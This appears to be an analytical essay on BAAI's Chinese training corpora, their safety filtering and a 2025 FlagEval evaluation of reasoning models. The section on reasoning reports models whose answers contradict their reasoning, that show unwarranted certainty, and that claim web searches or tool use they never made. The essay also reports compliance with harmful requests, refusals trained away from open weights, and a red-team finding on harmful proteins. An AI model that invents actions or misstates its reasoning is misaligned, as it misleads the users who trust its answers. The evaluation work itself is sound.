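In FlagEval's latest published comparison, *FlagEval Findings Report* (September 2025), Qin, Yue and colleagues tested reasoning models on text and image questions that a program can mark. Lin is a contributor to this report but not an author of the FlagEval-Arena or FlagEvalMM papers.

The University of Hong Kong used questions in Chinese to test 37 Chinese and American models released up to the same month. *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the hardest problems, which were at the level of academic olympiads. OpenAI's models also led decisively in reasoning about images, though Doubao 1.5 Pro was competitive.

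Results from 2026 depend heavily on the subject. *PetroBench* (May 2026), a petroleum engineering test, found no systematic gap between four Chinese models and four foreign ones. The Chinese models averaged 50.3% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 46.7% for the foreign models, but the foreign models did better on short written answers, averaging 8.03 against 7.48. These group averages are weak evidence of which country had the best single model.

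*DLawBench* (June 2026) ranks models on legal consultations in which the model has to question a client before giving advice. Even on Chinese law, OpenAI's models took the first three places and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth. GPT-5.5 scored 0.612 for resolving the case. The best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, came fifth with 0.500, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.468. Kimi was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on inquiry, one of the measures of how well a model gathers information, where Kimi scored 0.456 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.635.

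## Safety: training data, harmful requests and reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Lin treated safety mainly as a question of training data. In the June lecture she traced bias and ethical problems largely to the foundation model, which she said gets human values from its training corpus. Developers in China and abroad usually trained on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Little of its text is Chinese, and by Lin's figures only 17% of the sites supplying that text were in China. BAAI trained its own models on Chinese data it had been collecting since 2019, more than 99% of it from domestic sites.

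Lin preferred domestic sites because they have an ICP registration, which the Chinese state requires of websites. She said this made their content more reliable. Registration lets the authorities identify who runs a site and gives the owner a strong reason not to publish anything that could get it shut down, but it doesn't show that the content is true.

Lin's argument conflates three meanings of "safe" data: that it is accurate, that it won't teach a model to cause harm, and that it complies with Chinese content rules. Site registration helps mostly with compliance. A registered site may give an outdated medicine dose, which is wrong and possibly dangerous but breaks no content rule. An accurate, lawful chemistry text can still help someone poison people. An accurate foreign article on a censored political subject may harm no reader but could get a Chinese developer into trouble.

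The state has also produced data for that narrower purpose. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* reports that a committee of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released a public dataset of officially approved text. It is about an eighth the size of the filtered Common Crawl text that OpenAI used for GPT-3, so a developer would also need a lot of other data.

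The 17% figure is a share of sites, not of text, and Lin did not say what was wrong with the other 83%. Some of those sites are surely spam, but others must carry ordinary writing by Chinese speakers outside mainland China, and leaving that writing out also biases the corpus.

### The corpora BAAI opened

BAAI began publishing Chinese training data in November 2023 under the name Chinese Corpora Internet, or CCI.

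| Corpus | Released | Size | Main safety filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCI 1.0 | November 2023 | 104 GB | Keywords, spam removal |
| CCI 2.0 | April 2024 | 501 GB | Keywords, spam removal |
| CCI3.0-HQ | October 2024 | 500 GB | Exclusion of unsafe and adult websites |
| CCI4.0 | June 2025 | 35 TB | Sensitive words, toxicity scores, removal of personal data |

The text in BAAI's *CCI Data* (2023) came entirely from sites in mainland China. BAAI used a classifier to discard poor writing, removed duplicates and screened out material from the main Chinese evaluation sets. The dataset dates from the same month that BAAI disclosed the GSM8K leak in Aquila2. GSM8K is in English, so screening for Chinese tests would probably not have caught that leak.

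BAAI said version 2.0 was meant to address a scarcity of "high-quality safety datasets" in Chinese, but its safety filter still relied on keywords. Such a filter takes little computing power, but it can remove a page warning about a drug along with a page selling it, and it misses bad advice written in ordinary words.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a more elaborate process in *CCI3.0-HQ*, though most of it concerns quality. They had Qwen2-72B, a large Alibaba model, rate 145,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. On a sample of these ratings, people and GPT-4 agreed with it more than 80% of the time. Using Qwen2-72B on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a classifier less than a hundredth of its size to imitate the ratings, then ran it on about 1.5 billion samples and kept those that scored at least 3. In a test, Qwen2-72B agreed with 86% of the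 classifier's approvals. The classifier's published scores imply that it found only about 38% of the pages Qwen2-72B rated highly, so the filter threw away a good deal of useful text.

Lin is the last of nine authors on *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper about the newest corpus. The corpus includes about 22.5 terabytes of English web text from Nemotron-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Its 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web text come from more than ten existing collections, including FineWeb-2, which also draws on Common Crawl. BAAI's policy in 2023 was to rely almost entirely on domestic sites, but for this corpus it depended much more on filtering pages by their content and less on where they came from. Liu and colleagues do not say what share of the Chinese text is domestic.

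To filter the Chinese text, the team first converted it to simplified characters and removed passages with sensitive words. It later deleted duplicates, scored quality with several classifiers, and measured how hard each text was for a language model to predict. Within each of 26 subject areas, it dropped the least predictable 0.5% of texts, assuming they were mostly garbled. It also removed personal data and scored texts for toxicity. Liu and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee that all sensitive or harmful content was removed, and advise extra safeguards for sensitive uses.

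BAAI's documentation of CCI4.0 is a bit careless. The paper gives the dataset's size as both 35 terabytes and 35 trillion tokens, which are different quantities. It also reports 4.5 billion synthetic reasoning examples, while BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* reports about 430 million.

A company could build on a good part of CCI4.0, an open dataset, but it would have to check each source's licence. Much of the main release is under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. BAAI put sources with other or mixed licences in a separate release, and one of its Chinese sources, MAP-CC, forbids commercial use. For Nemotron-CC, BAAI releases only its own quality scores and descriptive data, so users have to get the text elsewhere. They must also share their contact details and promise not to use the data in experiments that harm people.

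### Does cleaner data give a model better values?

BAAI's experiments on its filtering support part of Lin's argument. Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of different Chinese corpora. The model trained on CCI3.0-HQ averaged 35.0% across ten tests, compared with 32.6% for the model trained on CCI3.0 before the quality filter. In 2025 Liu and colleagues trained models on English text with and without its least predictable samples. Removing them raised the average score from 29.7% to 30.0%, a gain too small to mean much. But when they sorted Chinese text into 20 levels of quality and trained a model on each, scores rose steadily with quality.

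Liu and colleagues also found some support for Lin's view that a model needs Chinese text. A model trained on the all-Chinese CCI3.0-HQ averaged 32.4% on Chinese exam questions, while one trained on the newer CCI4.0 averaged 28.3%. They attributed the gap to CCI4.0 being only about 20% Chinese.

These tests all measured knowledge, reading and common sense, not bias, toxicity or willingness to help with something harmful, so the 2025 experiments did not test Lin's claim about values. To test it, BAAI would need to train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, tune both the same way and compare their responses to loaded or harmful requests. BAAI already had the filters and the small models, so this would have taken fairly little extra work.

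### The 2025 study of reasoning models

BAAI's evaluators examined safety more directly in their September 2025 study of reasoning models, which lists Lin among its 29 contributors. The names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate her role.

The team wanted questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. It took 41 text problems from university courses, 36 programming problems from contests held since May 2025, and 31 recent Connections puzzles from the New York Times, in which a player sorts 16 words into four groups. Team members wrote other questions themselves, including some about obscure facts, such as how many goals Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. The set also included 103 questions about recent scientific papers, tests of following instructions, and 281 questions about images. The team called the result contamination-free only "to some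 extent", a fair qualification because people outside a company cannot see all of its model's training data.

Each model normally answered every question four times. These are some of the main scores, in per cent, with the standard deviation across the four runs:

| Model | Course problems | Connections | Programming | Obscure facts | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 76.2 ± 3.1 | 93.5 ± 2.6 | 74.3 ± 5.6 | 84.0 ± 3.2 | 60.3 ± 1.0 |
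| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 ± 3.1 | 67.7 ± 3.7 | 33.1 ± 3.7 | 81.4 ± 3.2 | 61.2 ± 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 62.8 ± 4.2 | 53.2 ± 5.6 | 21.3 ± 2.8 | 68.6 ± 2.5 | 38.3 ± 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 62.2 ± 10.1 | 50.0 ± 4.2 | 16.2 ± 2.9 | 73.7 ± 6.1 | – |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 50.8 ± 5.5 | 27.2 ± 1.5 | 63.5 ± 3.2 | – |

The error bars show how much a score varied when the model tried the same questions again, but not how much it could vary with a different choice of questions. With only 41 course problems, that second source of variation gives GPT-5's score a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the gap between Claude and DeepSeek-R1 is too small to be meaningful. GPT-5's lead on Connections is far too large to be due to chance.

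The programming scores need more caution because a program that solved the problem but read its input in the wrong format got no marks. The team counted this as a failure to follow instructions. GPT-5-mini scored 68.4% at low effort, 25.7% at medium and 75.7% at high, which is hard to explain by programming ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost some marks on the course problems by ignoring the required answer format.

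Reasoning before answering helped much more with text than with images. With reasoning switched on, Claude's score on Connections rose from 34.7% to 53.2%, but its image score rose only from 35.6% to 38.3%. Models often misread a diagram at the start and then reasoned carefully from that mistake.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the end of the text tests

The team later revised the study to add Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. In a single run, the model solved all 41 course problems, 30 of the 31 Connections puzzles, and 17 of the 19 puzzles in each of two other sets. The team then stopped updating the text tests.

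The team had little reason to continue the test. When a model answers 30 of 31 questions correctly, the next one can improve by only one question, so the test is no longer useful for comparing them. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had already come close to a perfect score on Connections. Contamination was also becoming more likely as the questions aged. The team could have written harder questions, but the new scores would not have been comparable with the old ones.

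The image questions stayed difficult for longer. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 69.4%, but it scored only 47.1% on questions about space and position and 44.7% on visual puzzles and games.

### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

The team marked the answers and also had another language model read the tested models' reasoning and record particular faults. FlagEval's *A Preliminary Contamination-Free Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, the study's project page, gives examples of four: a final answer that differs from the conclusion of the reasoning, unwarranted certainty, invented web searches, and invented use of other tools.

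**Contradictory answers** were rare on the course problems, at 0.6% for Claude and 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a set of difficult word puzzles the rate rose to 14.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude stayed at zero. In one case, Gemini's reasoning described writing a program to test possible solutions and arrived at a wrong one. Its answer to the user was correct, although that solution appeared nowhere in the reasoning. (There was no evidence that it had run a program either.)

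Unwarranted certainty, where the reasoning expressed doubt but the answer didn't, was far more common. On the word puzzles, the judge model found it in 34.7% of Claude's attempts, 80.0% of DeepSeek-V3.1's and 93.7% of the original Qwen3-235B's. This matters because most users read only the answer.

On questions about obscure facts, the tone of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers nearly always matched that of its reasoning, but both were confident. It answered every question and got 18.6% wrong. Claude declined to answer 14.7% of the time with reasoning on and 7.7% with it off, so in this case reasoning seems to have helped it identify questions it couldn't answer.

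Gemini 2.5 Pro also claimed to have searched the web on 40.4% of the factual questions, although the team had not turned search on. When asked to guess where a photograph was taken, it claimed a search in 64.8% of attempts. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was much lower on the factual questions, at 10.3%, but almost the same for photographs, at 63.6%. An invented search is worse than an ordinary mistake because it might reasonably lead a person to trust the answer more.

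These percentages depend on the judge model, which can misread a long and messy chain of reasoning. Google provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, so the summarising might have introduced some of the odd claims. OpenAI provided no usable reasoning for GPT-5, and the team could not check the strongest model in the original study for these faults.

### Harmful requests and open models

The study also tested how often models complied with harmful requests and found open-weight models more vulnerable. Its harm score is high when a model doesn't refuse and gives a specific, convincing answer. On 120 such requests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.0%, compared with 5.8% for Claude with reasoning on and 3.3% to 5.8% for GPT-5. In their reasoning, most models identified the request as controversial, but many still gave details.

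A model's score seems to depend more on its developer than on whether it is open or closed. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored about 2%, the lowest in the comparison. The closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.7%, nearly as high as DeepSeek-R1, and Grok-3-mini, also closed, did worse than both.

These figures also bear on Lin's claim about the corpus. The original Qwen3-235B can answer with or without reasoning, using the same parameters and training data. Its harm score was 12.5% without reasoning and 30.0% with it, equivalent to 15 and 36 harmful answers. Other models changed less, or in the opposite direction, but this result alone shows that a clean corpus doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. Lin said only that the foundation model "largely" determines this, which allows for other causes, but a developer who relied mainly on filtering would be making a mistake.

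The finding is still awkward for Lin, who has urged more organisations to release foundation models that anyone can download and use commercially. BAAI had released more than 200 open models by June 2026, with over a billion downloads, according to NetEase's *200+AI专家集结北京* (2026). Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot watch for abuse, block a user or fix a weakness for everyone at once, as a company running a closed model can.

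Lin's best reply would be that refusing harmful requests depends on how a developer tunes a model, and that open models can do it well. GPT-OSS does, and the July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 9.2%, down from 30.0% for its predecessor. Openness also helps outsiders find faults. The FlagEval team could read the full reasoning of DeepSeek and Qwen, but got only summaries from Google and nothing useful for GPT-5.

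This answers the charge that open models are carelessly made, but it doesn't deal with deliberate misuse. The study measured models as their developers released them, and someone with the parameters can train the refusals away, so careful tuning offers little protection. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the corpus might offer more, because the model would contain less of it, although a determined user could try to teach it the missing material. Lin's emphasis on data could therefore be more useful for open models than for closed ones. However, BAAI's published filters aren't designed for this. They look for adult sites, sensitive words, toxic language and personal data, and a scientific paper with dangerous details would pass most of them.

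### Severe risk

BAAI has acknowledged at least one way AI could contribute to a catastrophe. At its June 2026 conference, it presented an agent for finding risks from harmful proteins. According to Zhidongxi, BAAI said a red-team experiment had confirmed that AI agents can help someone identify and obtain such proteins, and it promised a test report soon. This risk is more serious than the hostile questions Lin had described putting to a chatbot in 2023. Without the report, it is hard to know how much the agents added to what a trained biologist could do alone.

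On whether people could lose control of AI, BAAI's chair, Huang Tiejun, compared AI to a child that has conflicts with its parents but cannot be separated from them. He was speaking with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who firmly rejected the idea that AI would replace humans and called himself an incurable optimist. Huang's comparison implies that there will be conflict, but it doesn't address how likely a disaster is or what BAAI would do to prevent one.

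Some speakers at the conference had darker expectations. Whitfield Diffie, who won the Turing Award for his work on cryptography, predicted that machine intelligence would run the world by 2050. According to NetEase, he didn't expect a war. He argued that people like having things done for them and will keep handing over tasks until machines do everything. Diffie thought the current practice of correcting systems through feedback worked poorly. He wanted developers to write an exact specification, build a program and prove mathematically that the program meets the specification, and he hoped AI would help with the proofs. The specification may be the hardest part for a language model, since nobody knows how to define "harmless" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

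Andrew Barto, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, warned that a badly designed reward can lead a system to achieve its goal in a perverse way. BAAI showed that it takes safety seriously by inviting such speakers, but their views aren't its policy. In Zhidongxi's account of the conference, BAAI announced no level of danger at which it would refuse to release a model.

Zhidongxi doesn't quote Lin on any of this. Her 2023 lecture covered bias, ethics and lawful content, but not catastrophic misuse or loss of control. That is weak evidence of what she believes, because the lecture was about bringing large models into industry, and her recent public work has mostly been about chips.
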